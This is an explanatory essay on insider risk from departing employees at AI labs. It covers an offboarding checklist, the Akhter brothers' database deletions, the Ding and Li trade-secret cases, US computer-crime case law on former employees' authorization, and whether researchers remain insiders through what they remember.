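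1. Before anyone speaks to the person, list their accounts, keys, devices and outside services, and save the logs somewhere they cannot reach. Make sure that a second person holds every administrator password.
2. As the conversation begins, disable the main account, end open sessions, revoke tokens and cut remote connections. If several people are leaving together, do this for all of them at once.
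3. Within the hour, lock company devices and cancel badges, then change the shared passwords the person knew, starting with those that give privileged access.
4. The same day, close accounts at outside providers and remove personal addresses from shared folders.
5. Over the next few days, give each automated job a new owner and replace its keys. This takes longer because cancelling a key without warning can break a working product. For a leaver with privileged access, the risk of breaking something may be worth taking on the first day.
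6. Afterwards, search the logs backwards for unusual copying and keep watching for attempts to use the old credentials.

A case in the 2008 report shows why the second half of step one matters. A company's only system administrator changed every password and then quit without notice. He refused to hand over the passwords until the company paid him for his last two days, and it could not use its own systems in the meantime.

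A friendly resignation needs a gentler process. The engineer in case (A) needs access to hand over her projects, but her employer can reduce her permissions to what the handover requires, make the list in step one immediately and check her recent activity before she leaves. Sending everyone home on the day they resign would prevent theft during the notice period, but it would also teach people like the salesman to do their copying before they resign.

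### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Court papers call it Company-1, and The Record, citing Bloomberg, identifies it as Opexus. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, the company fired them both in an online meeting on February 18, 2025, after it discovered Sohaib's conviction. Opexus later conceded that its background checks had not been thorough enough, TechSpot reports.

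The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out the rest of that day almost minute by minute. All the times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company fires both brothers. It disables Sohaib's Windows account and his remote connection. |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected. |
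| 4:56 | Muneeb opens an agency's database, blocks other users from connecting to it or changing it, and deletes it. |
| 4:58 | He deletes a live Department of Homeland Security database. |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases. |
| 5:14 | Sohaib predicts a raid on the house. Muneeb says he will clean up. |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear the logs on a Windows server. |
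| 5:52 | The deletions end, with about 96 databases gone. |
| 6:22 to 6:31 | He attaches a USB drive to his company laptop, copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and removes the drive. |
| 11:16 | He creates a compressed archive on the same laptop. |

The deletions took 56 minutes, or about 35 seconds per database, though the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict gives "several hours". The company had carried out the second step of a sound exit for only one brother. TechSpot reports that it forgot about Muneeb. His remark that he was "still connected" suggests an open session, in which case disabling his account might not have been enough without also cutting the connection. It was also risky to let one employee's account delete so many databases, belonging to several agencies, without anyone else's approval.

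Closing Muneeb's account at 4:50 would have saved the databases, but not the EEOC files he copied after 6:22. Those were already on the laptop, so he needed no connection to take them. To protect them, the company would have had to lock the laptop remotely or collect it before the meeting. Both laptops stayed out of its control for days. Prosecutors say a co-conspirator erased them on February 21 by reinstalling their operating systems. The evening before, Muneeb had tried at least three times to get into a laptop that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security. On February 24 he drove to Texas with an identity card that a government agency had issued. Opexus could not cancel that card itself, so a contractor's exit list for an employee has to include whatever the contractor's customers have issued.

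Some of the access was outside the company's control. The indictment accuses Muneeb of copying about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, including credentials for an EEOC website that the company maintained. Prosecutors say he tried them on other sites, got into hundreds of email accounts, and was still using victims' airline, hotel and bank accounts in December 2025, more than nine months after the company fired him. Only the victims could end this access, by changing the password everywhere they had used it. Sohaib had looked up one of these passwords for his brother on February 1, 17 days before the meeting, so the dismissal cannot have prompted that part of the scheme.

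The Record, relying on Bloomberg, reports that the deletions caused some agencies to permanently lose every public-records request they had received between February 14 and 18, and that another agency lost a month of records.

An analyst following VERIS would record Muneeb as an external actor because he had been dismissed about six minutes before he acted. Prosecutors likewise treated his access as unauthorized from the moment he was dismissed, even though his credentials still worked.

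Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. TechSpot reports that he later sent handwritten letters from prison trying to withdraw the plea. Sohaib signed a plea agreement on the same day but backed out in the courtroom when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the judge ruled that the jury could still see the statement of facts Sohaib had signed, because the agreement waived his right to keep it out.

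On May 7 the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The Justice Department first announced September 9 as his sentencing date. Its case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, but does not name either brother.

### Two departures from AI developers

Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li worked at companies that build frontier models. In both cases, the alleged copying took place before the engineer resigned, while they still had a working account and were allowed to use it.

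Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. According to his indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied text from the files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he took a role at one Chinese AI company and founded another.

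Google caught a later, smaller upload that he made from China on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on December 26, with January 5 as his last day. On December 29 Google learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, and only then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

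A search of the 30 days before Ding's resignation would have found the December upload but missed everything from the first year, which was most of what he took. He started copying files 19 months before he gave notice, so a lab that wants to catch someone like him has to monitor copying throughout employment. His departure still mattered, because Google looked back far enough to find the earlier copying around the time he left. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

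Li's alleged theft fits CERT's pattern much better. He was an early engineer at xAI, which develops the Grok models. In a civil suit filed in August 2025, xAI alleges that he accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, and copied confidential files to a personal system on July 25, the day of the last payment for the shares. He resigned three days later. The company says it discovered the copying from its security logs on August 11, and that Li admitted at a meeting that week that he had taken files. If so, xAI found out two weeks after he resigned, too late to stop him by closing an account.

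xAI went to court, and in early September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor while xAI established that he no longer had its files. The order was a precaution and did not decide whether the allegations were true. Restricting his work as well as his files makes sense because an engineer can delete a document and still remember what was in it. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged enough wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

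## Former employees and "without authorization" in US computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 to punish people who break into computers, is the main law that determines whether a former employee in the United States commits a federal crime by logging in with a password that still works. Most of its offenses depend on "authorization", which it does not define, and it has no rule for people leaving a job, so judges have had to decide when a departing employee's authorization ends. One appeals court held that it ends when the employee turns against the employer, and another that it ends when the employer withdraws permission, which raises the question of what counts as withdrawal.

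### The offenses

The Act is section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Its broadest offense is obtaining information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. Almost anything online is a protected computer, since the term includes any machine used in interstate commerce or communication. A person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

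Separate offenses cover damage, which the Act defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. Deleting a database counts as damage, but copying one usually doesn't, because the original remains intact and available.

| Offense | What the person does | Can someone with valid access commit it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Obtains information by accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access | Yes, by exceeding that access |
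| (a)(4) | Does the same with intent to defraud, and obtains something of value | Yes, by exceeding that access |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage without authorization | Yes |
| (a)(5)(B) and (C) | Accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage, recklessly or otherwise | No |

In (a)(5)(A), "without authorization" applies to the damage, not the access. A current administrator with full access to a company's systems can therefore commit that offense.

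A first offense of obtaining information carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, or if the information was worth more than $5,000, as a frontier lab's training code surely would be. Intentional damage can carry ten years. Victims can also sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating counts towards that sum. The same words govern lawsuits and prosecutions, so a judge who reads "without authorization" broadly to help an employer also broadens the crime, and many of the narrower readings come from judges who recognized this.

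Regional courts of appeals, called circuits, interpret the Act for the trial courts in their areas, and circuits can disagree with each other until the Supreme Court settles a point. The Ninth Circuit matters most to AI labs because it covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

### Authorization that ends with loyalty

Jacob Citrin identified properties for a group of real estate companies to buy, and they lent him a laptop for the work. According to the companies, he decided to quit and go into business for himself, in breach of his contract. Before returning the laptop, he erased everything on it, including evidence of his misconduct. He used a secure-erasure program, which overwrites deleted files so that nobody can recover them, and the companies had no copies.

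A trial judge dismissed the companies' suit, but the Seventh Circuit revived it. In *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin*, Judge Posner (2006) took the alleged facts as true, as a judge must at that stage, and held that Citrin's authorization had ended when he resolved to destroy the files. Posner relied on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Citrin could use the laptop only because he was the companies' agent, and a serious breach of loyalty ends an agency even if the employer doesn't know about it. Citrin pointed out that his contract let him "return or destroy" data when he left. Posner thought it very unlikely that the companies had meant to let him destroy data they had no copies of and would have wanted, "if only to nail Citrin for misconduct".

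On this theory, authorization can end before anyone but the employee knows he is leaving. The sales representative who spent a month forwarding confidential emails before he resigned would have been without authorization for much of that month, even though he was using his own password. Employers would welcome this result because so much copying happens before employees give notice. But the theory makes a routine login criminal because of what the person was thinking, and someone who opens a work file while considering a rival's offer cannot tell whether he is committing a crime.

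### Authorization that ends with the employer's decision

Three years later the Ninth Circuit declined to follow Posner. Christopher Brekka worked for LVRC, which ran an addiction treatment center in Nevada. He commuted from Florida and often emailed work documents to his own computer. No company rule or written contract forbade this. In August 2003, while negotiating to buy a share of the business, he sent himself and his wife its financial statement, its marketing budget and other papers. In early September he sent himself a list of past and current patients. The negotiations failed, and he left in mid-September.

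In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka*, LVRC argued that Brekka had lost his authorization when he began collecting documents for his own purposes. Judge Ikuta (2009) held that authorization "depends on actions taken by the employer", and that LVRC had given Brekka permission to use the computer and had not withdrawn it. She relied on the Act's definition of exceeding authorized access, which assumes that a person can break an employer's limits and still have authorization. Fairness also supported her reading, because courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor, and an employee whose employer has not rescinded his access has no reason to know that a disloyal purpose makes his login a federal crime.

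Ikuta's argument is stronger. An employer can observe and record its own decisions and tell the employee about them, but it can't do the same with an employee's change of heart. The drawback is that the CFAA does little about what employees do before they leave, and it did not prohibit Brekka from emailing himself the patient list.

LVRC also claimed that Brekka had logged in after he left. On November 19, 2004, 14 months after his departure, a contractor that monitored LVRC's website saw someone using an administrative account with the username "cbrekka@fountainridge.com" and the password "cbrekka". Nobody had closed the account, which let someone in and made it hard to prove who it was. Both sides accepted that Brekka would have been without authorization if he had used the account after leaving, but LVRC couldn't show that he had. He had left the password in an email on his old work computer,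 which other employees then used. The login came through an internet provider in Northern California while he was attending a meeting in San Francisco, but this located the provider's server, not the user. LVRC's own expert also reported a login from Brekka's computer in September 2005, ten months after the contractor said he had disabled the account.

### Sabotage on the way out

The ruling in Brekka's favor does not protect an employee who damages an employer's systems. Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a Texas company that built websites for car dealers. Upset that the company had fired a colleague, he spent a weekend deleting hundreds of files, disabling backups and diverting executives' email, then left his resignation letter. He still had full access to the systems at the time.

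In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the defendant argued that he could not have caused damage without authorization, because deleting files and changing settings was part of his job. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld his conviction. It held that his general authority to delete files for the company's benefit did not give him permission to cause the damage he was charged with under section 1030(a)(5)(A).

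Posner could have decided Citrin's case on the same provision alone. Before he turned to the theory that disloyal employees lose their authorization, he held that loading the erasure program onto the laptop, whether from the internet or a disk, could count as transmitting a program that causes damage. Prosecutors could likewise have charged Muneeb Akhter with intentional damage for deleting databases even if he had still been authorized to log in after his dismissal.

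### Borrowing a colleague's password

In David Nosal's case, the Ninth Circuit considered the same people before and after they lost their access. Nosal was a regional director at Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm. In 2004, after the firm passed him over for promotion, he said he would leave, then agreed to stay for a year as a contractor to finish some open searches. Meanwhile, he was secretly setting up a competitor with several colleagues, and they wanted data from Searcher, Korn/Ferry's internal database of more than a million executives.

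The colleagues first downloaded data with their own passwords while they still worked there. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled that this was not a crime under the CFAA, because they were allowed to use Searcher and had only broken rules on using the information. The court described access "without authorization" as applying to outside hackers, and exceeding authorized access as applying to inside hackers who get into files closed to them.

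Korn/Ferry revoked Nosal's computer access on December 8, 2004, while he was still its contractor. It also revoked the access of two colleagues, Becky Christian and Mark Jacobson, when they left in 2005. Nosal's former assistant stayed at the company at his request. On three occasions that year, Christian or Jacobson logged in with the assistant's password and took data for the new business, including information on 2,400 executives. A jury convicted Nosal for his part in this, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

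The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions by two votes to one. In *United States v. Nosal*, Judge McKeown (2016) held that authorization means permission and that only Korn/Ferry could give or withdraw it. Revoking a person's access "closes both the front door and the back door". The assistant could not restore that access, because the firm had never given her the power to admit people it had shut out. Nosal argued that as a contractor he was still entitled to information from the database. McKeown replied that he could ask employees for research on his open searches, but that this did not give him permission to enter the database, and that none of the downloads concerned those searches.

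Judge Reinhardt dissented, arguing that the case was about password sharing, which millions of people do in breach of some company's rules. The assistant had permission to use Searcher and chose to lend that access. He observed that nobody would have violated the Act if Christian had dictated the steps over the phone and the assistant had typed them. He found no principle in the majority's reasoning that separated Nosal's group from a woman who logs into her husband's bank account to pay a bill, at his request but against the bank's terms.

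McKeown's main answer was that Nosal's offense required an intent to defraud, which the helpful spouse does not have. This only partly meets the objection, because (a)(2) uses the same words without requiring any such intent, as Reinhardt pointed out. McKeown's better argument was that if any current employee could authorize anyone, a firm could not shut out a former employee who still had one friend in the office. The bank example also differs because the bank has not told that particular spouse to stay out. McKeown relied on the fact that Nosal had received individual notice after long negotiations, and left cases with "a less stark revocation" undecided.

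A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted that the opinion does not make clear whether the access rights ended simply because the jobs did or because Korn/Ferry took some more formal step to revoke them. In a footnote, McKeown wrote that Brekka's authorization had ended with his employment, not because his password expired. She added that an expired password does not necessarily end authorization, since people often let passwords lapse on accounts they have every right to use.

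### A gate that nobody closed

Robert Steele's case resembles the forgotten token more closely than Nosal's does. He was a vice president and backup systems administrator at a government contractor and resigned to join a competitor. The company took back his laptop and ended his main access but overlooked an administrative account. Over about nine months, he used that account to enter the company's server almost 80,000 times, reading documents and emails about contracts that his new employer was also seeking.

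In *United States v. Steele* (2014), an unpublished decision, the Fourth Circuit rejected a former employee's argument that he still had authorization because the company had not changed the password. Steele had been given access because of his job, which he had since left. The company's failure to change the password did not mean it wanted him to keep reading its email. Steele had also promised in his resignation letter not to access the system again, which made it hard for him to claim that he had misunderstood.

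The Supreme Court complicated this in 2021 in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who took money to look up a woman's license plate in a law enforcement database. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the Act covers people who enter areas of a computer that are "off limits" to them, not people who enter permitted areas for bad reasons. It called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot access a system or a particular area within it.

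Whether a former employee's access is "without authorization" depends on which limits count. If only technological limits count, Steele was authorized because the server accepted his password, but if permission counts, his authorization ended when he resigned. The Court expressly left open whether the test looks only at technological limits or also at contracts and policies.

A password check is a technological limit, but its purpose is to admit particular people. As McKeown observed before *Van Buren*, a thief who used a stolen Korn/Ferry password would plainly be without authorization, even though the computer would let him in. Someone in Steele's position knows that he has resigned, which weakens the best argument for looking only at technology, that nobody should go to prison for breaking a policy buried in an employee handbook.

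The Third Circuit has since considered the question for current employees in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, a case brought by a debt-collection firm. NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025) reproduces Judge Ambro's opinion in full. In January 2021 Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager, was at home with COVID when the firm discovered that a state license needed renewing that day. She could not remember a password. With her permission, her colleague Jamie Badaczewski logged into the firm's network as Durenleau and opened a spreadsheet called "My Passwords.xlsx". The next day Badaczewski emailed the spreadsheet to Durenleau. Both women broke the firm's password rules. Durenleau resigned in February, the firm fired Badaczewski in March, and in April it sued them under the CFAA.

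The women were former employees by then, but Ambro considered their status when they used the computer. He held that, "absent evidence of code-based hacking", an employer cannot use the Act against current employees for breaking workplace computer policies. He compared the women's access to a road with its gates up, even if the firm's policies were signs that "all told the women to stop and turn around".

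Ambro limited the holding to current employees, so it does not help Steele, although he did not hack anything either. The firm had cited cases about people who were not current employees, and Ambro called their circumstances "wholly distinct". In one, a 2015 Sixth Circuit decision, a company fired an independent contractor and told him not to report to work or contact anyone at the client. He logged on anyway, and the court held that he was without authorization. In another, a Pennsylvania trial court described non-employees who persuaded an employee to share protected information as "akin to hackers".

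The treatment of Badaczewski is harder to reconcile with Nosal's case. Ambro wrote that she had access "with Durenleau's credentials", which seems to imply that Durenleau could grant access by lending them. McKeown denied Nosal's assistant that power. The cases differ because Badaczewski was herself an employee with authorized access to the firm's systems. Ambro added, as a fallback, that she had not intentionally exceeded her access because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. Neither reason would help a former employee who knew she had lost her access.

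NRA Group told the Supreme Court that the ruling had ruled out a reading of the law that *Van Buren* left open, and quoted a Utah trial court's view that hacking a password is not the only way to lack authorization. The Court refused to hear the case on March 30, 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). A refusal does not endorse the decision below, so the question about contracts and policies remains open. But the appeals courts that have heard cases about people who had left their jobs have not treated a password the employer failed to disable as permission. Prosecutors took the same view in the Akhter case.

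### Who does the accessing

Reinhardt's example of the dictated instructions also raises the problem of a current employee who lets somebody else's software act in her account, which AI tools have made more common. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem involving shopping in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can carry out tasks on sites such as Amazon's. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, and a trial judge had ordered it to, finding that it was probably accessing Amazon's computers without authorization.

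The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity's Comet AI agent. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) explains that the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* also reports this conclusion. The judges limited the ruling to the evidence before them.

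The decision does not undermine Nosal's conviction, because Christian typed the assistant's password herself. It might matter if a former employee ran a tool that guided a current employee's browser through the lab's systems. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the current employee could be the one accessing the systems, with authorization. A prosecutor would probably answer that the former employee had used her to get around the revocation of his own access. No court has had to choose between those descriptions.

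### The law applied to four people

The Justice Department's charging policy narrows the range of likely prosecutions. In May 2022 the department told prosecutors to charge access without authorization only if nobody with the power to authorize the defendant had done so, and the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. An owner can expressly revoke earlier permission, for example in a clear written notice that the person receives and understands. Under the policy, a charge of exceeding authorized access should involve areas that the computer's own code or settings close off, not ones that only a contract forbids. The policy does not bind employers who bring their own lawsuits, and a later administration can change it.

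The engineer serving notice (A) still has the lab's permission. If she copies training code that her account can open, she does not violate the CFAA under the Ninth Circuit's decisions, even if she means to take it to a competitor. The lab would have to rely on her contract or on trade secret law, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding. If she deleted the code to hurt the lab, however, she would be causing damage without authorization, which the CFAA prohibits. If the lab reduces her permissions for the handover and she finds a way into a folder that the system has closed to her, she exceeds her authorized access. She probably would not exceed it by opening a folder that the system still lets her open, even if the lab had told her by email not to.

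If the leaver with a live token (B) remembers it and uses it to read the lab's data, he is in much the same position as Steele. The lab closed his account when he left, so he had notice that his permission had ended, and the lab's failure to cancel one token did not renew that permission. A defense lawyer could still argue that, under *Van Buren*, access with a working token is authorized. That argument is reasonable until a higher court rejects it, but judges who accepted it would be treating the lab's oversight as consent. He has a much better defense if he has forgotten the token and an old script keeps running, because the Act punishes people who access a computer intentionally, and he would not know that anything was happening.

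The former researcher (C) is outside the Act as long as she uses only what she remembers, because she does not access the lab's computers. An old First Circuit decision, which Posner described in Citrin's case, came surprisingly close to penalizing knowledge. A travel company's former employee used confidential information to build a program that collected data from its public website more efficiently than other visitors could, and the First Circuit held that he had exceeded his authorized access. That holding is difficult to defend after *Van Buren*, since the website was open to everyone. Even in that case, the former employee had to access his old employer's computer, which the researcher never needs to do.

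A contractor whose contract has lapsed is the hardest case of the four. Suppose the agency contractor (D) finishes his year on a Friday, and nobody renews the contract, tells him to stop or disables his account. On Monday he logs in and finishes a task because his manager at the lab expects it. The manager is still giving him work, which looks like continuing permission and gives him good reason to think he is allowed in. A prosecutor would struggle to show that he intentionally acted without authorization, let alone to satisfy the charging policy. If he logs in three months later from a rival's office, his case looks like Steele's. The lab could remove most of the doubt by telling him and the agency in writing the date and time his access ends.

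Security teams and courts can thus give the same person opposite labels. Most protective schemes still count the former employee as an insider until somebody cancels his token. A court would probably regard him as an outsider from the evening his account closed, which is how McKeown described Nosal and his colleagues after Korn/Ferry revoked their access. She cautioned that "insider" and "outsider" were only "descriptive proxies". A cleaner, for example, can be an insider at a company and still use its computers without authorization.

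## Whether researchers remain insiders through what they know

The former researcher in case (C) took no files and holds no working token, and computer crime law does not cover what she does from memory. CISA's definition still makes her an insider because of what she knows. The argument for including her has three premises:

1. Some of a lab's most valuable secrets are methods.
2. A person can remember a method well enough to use it somewhere else.
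3. Closing accounts and collecting laptops does not remove memories.

If all three premises hold, a researcher who has returned everything the lab gave her can still do some of the harm an insider could, but only the kinds that memory makes possible. Nobody disputes the premise about closed accounts. People are less sure how valuable the methods are and how much of a method one person can remember.

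In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for taking the risk seriously. They list former employees among 44 routes by which an adversary could learn a lab's methods. The experts they consulted thought this route feasible even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000. The report adds that some former employees may not realize that what they know is proprietary. But its only example is an engineer, apparently Linwei Ding, accused of uploading technical files before leaving to start a company. Ding copied documents, so he did not need to remember what was in them.

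Public examples of researchers taking a lab's method to a new employer purely from memory are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that it rarely happens, because conversations at the new employer don't leave a log entry the way a download does.

### What the methods are worth

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model its new owner trains, whereas a stolen model becomes less useful when a better one comes out. Applying the method takes chips, data and engineers, all of which a competing frontier lab has. The case for treating former researchers as insiders is therefore strongest when they move from one such lab to another.

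Other work suggests that secret methods matter less than this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, and only modestly to technology specific to one developer. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it let developers fit existing abilities into smaller and cheaper models. In the post *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, who works outside the AI companies, ranks algorithms and architecture as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge. His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data.

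These findings are evidence against the idea that one secret keeps a lab ahead for years. They are weaker evidence about what a departing researcher can give away. If researchers carry good ideas from lab to lab within months, developers will become alike, and a statistical comparison will find little that is specific to any of them, even if each idea was valuable while it was secret. A method that only makes models cheaper to run is also worth a lot to a company with millions of users.

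### What a person can carry

A method short enough to memorize can be among the most valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how hard it is to steal. The idea behind the transformer, the design used in most large language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked in a casual conversation.

Being able to describe a method is different from being able to make it work. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so documents alone do not pass it on. An engineer who can tell from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail has this kind of knowledge.

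The best-documented test of how much tacit knowledge matters comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers and compared the histories of several national programs for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The reprint in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) describes two attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb, one from documents and one largely from memory.

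The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given to Soviet intelligence. Even with these and Stalin's full support, the team took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the original project had taken. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

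The British team's position was closer to the former researcher's. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos but left their written records there. Back home, they helped compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They also could not stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their molds, and eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Early plans called for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff. The work took five years, and the resulting bomb was not an exact copy.

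This evidence has weaknesses, several of which MacKenzie points out. Both teams also had to produce plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The designers who stressed their own judgment had a motive to do so, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, though colleagues who favored a ban did not deny that judgment mattered. The Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, is a possible counterexample. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified material. They succeeded, but they only had to design it on paper, and most of the British team's trouble came in the workshop.

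Tacit knowledge protects an AI lab against someone who steals a document and has nobody to explain it. It does much less against a competitor who hires the person who wrote the document. According to MacKenzie, people can fill the gaps in written instructions if they belong to a similar technical culture, and frontier labs have very similar ones. A researcher's new colleagues already know how to run large training jobs. They can test a half-remembered idea on a small model in days and, unlike nuclear weapons designers, don't need to refine plutonium. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that leading AI researchers had built up "tribal knowledge" (quoted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*), which one of them described as almost impossible to replicate. This gives rivals a good reason to hire the people who have it.

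Knowledge of failed experiments may be the easiest kind for researchers to take to a new employer. Suppose a competitor has ten candidate methods, exactly one of which works, and each costs $5 million to test. Testing them in random order will take five and a half tests on average, costing $27.5 million. A new hire who remembers that three of the ten failed at her old lab cuts the average to four tests, or $20 million. She saves her employer $7.5 million without bringing any code or knowing which method works. Exact settings and data proportions are much harder to remember, and nobody can memorize a training dataset.

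### How quickly the knowledge ages

A departing researcher's knowledge loses value when a better method replaces the one she knows or when other people discover the same thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. Going by their eight-month figure, a company that learned all of a lab's methods on the day a researcher left, and then made no further progress, would need roughly twice as much computing power as the lab to get the same result after eight months, and eight times as much after two years.

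The calculation is crude because its data stop in 2023 and real companies keep advancing. Old methods also remain useful alongside newer ones, even after the lead disappears, as the transformer has since 2017.

How long a lead lasts depends on how well labs keep secrets. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that information about improvements seems to leak quickly, and that researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company could instead keep its innovations from the rest of the industry, through secrecy or because some innovations suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and software. A researcher who left with such a firm-specific innovation would find it less useful in her next job.

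Most of what she knows is therefore probably worth much less after a year or two, with occasional exceptions that nobody can identify in advance.

### Telling and doing

A former researcher can tell a competitor how her old lab trained its model, but she cannot hand over the model, because no one can memorize a trillion numbers. She also cannot delete a training run, hide a flaw in the code or read next month's results. If her account still worked, she might be able to do all of these things. Otherwise, she can only disclose what she knows, which does not include anything the lab discovers after she leaves.

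A former researcher may remember weaknesses in a lab's defenses, such as which outside service accepts a password without a second check, or that the help desk resets accounts for anyone who sounds hurried. An attacker could use either fact to get in. The lab can make this knowledge worthless by fixing the weakness, whereas it would have to stop using a training method to make knowledge of that method worthless.

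The argument that a former researcher remains an insider through what she remembers therefore holds for methods compact enough to remember and for weaknesses the lab hasn't fixed. It is not a reason to treat her as a threat to model weights or to the operation of the lab's systems. The security team can do little about what she remembers, since she has no account to monitor. The lab can rely only on the law and on whatever it did earlier to limit what she learned.

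### Trade secrets in the memory

Trade-secret law can protect information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, whether or not the information is on paper.

In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a firm's client list was a trade secret whether a former employee had written it down or remembered it. Robert Martin had worked for an actuarial firm with about 500 clients and had signed no employment contract or promise not to compete. He left to run his own business and took no confidential documents, according to *Supreme Court of Ohio Rules That Memorized Lists May Constitute Trade Secrets* (2008). He then won over 15 of the firm's clients using information he had memorized. Employer Law Report's *A Case of Mind Control* (2008) puts the damages at nearly $26,000. One aim of the ruling, according to York University's *Is Knowledge Now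 Infringing On Trade Secret?*, was to stop people from memorizing information to sell it or to compete with their employer.

However, employees are free to take their general knowledge, skill and experience with them when they leave. A client list is easy to separate from skill at pension calculations, but the line is much harder to draw when a researcher chooses one training setting over another. She may not know whether she is using a secret from her last job or the instinct she developed there.

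Some employers have argued that a court can act before a secret is used. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a judge can keep someone out of a new job because she could not do it without drawing on what she knows. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, who ran PepsiCo's business in California, knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year when he accepted a job at Quaker Oats selling the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. The Seventh Circuit upheld an order that kept him out of the job until May 1995, about six months after he resigned. The judges thought he could hardly make decisions for Quaker without relying on PepsiCo's plans, and they also gave weight to his lack of candor about the move.

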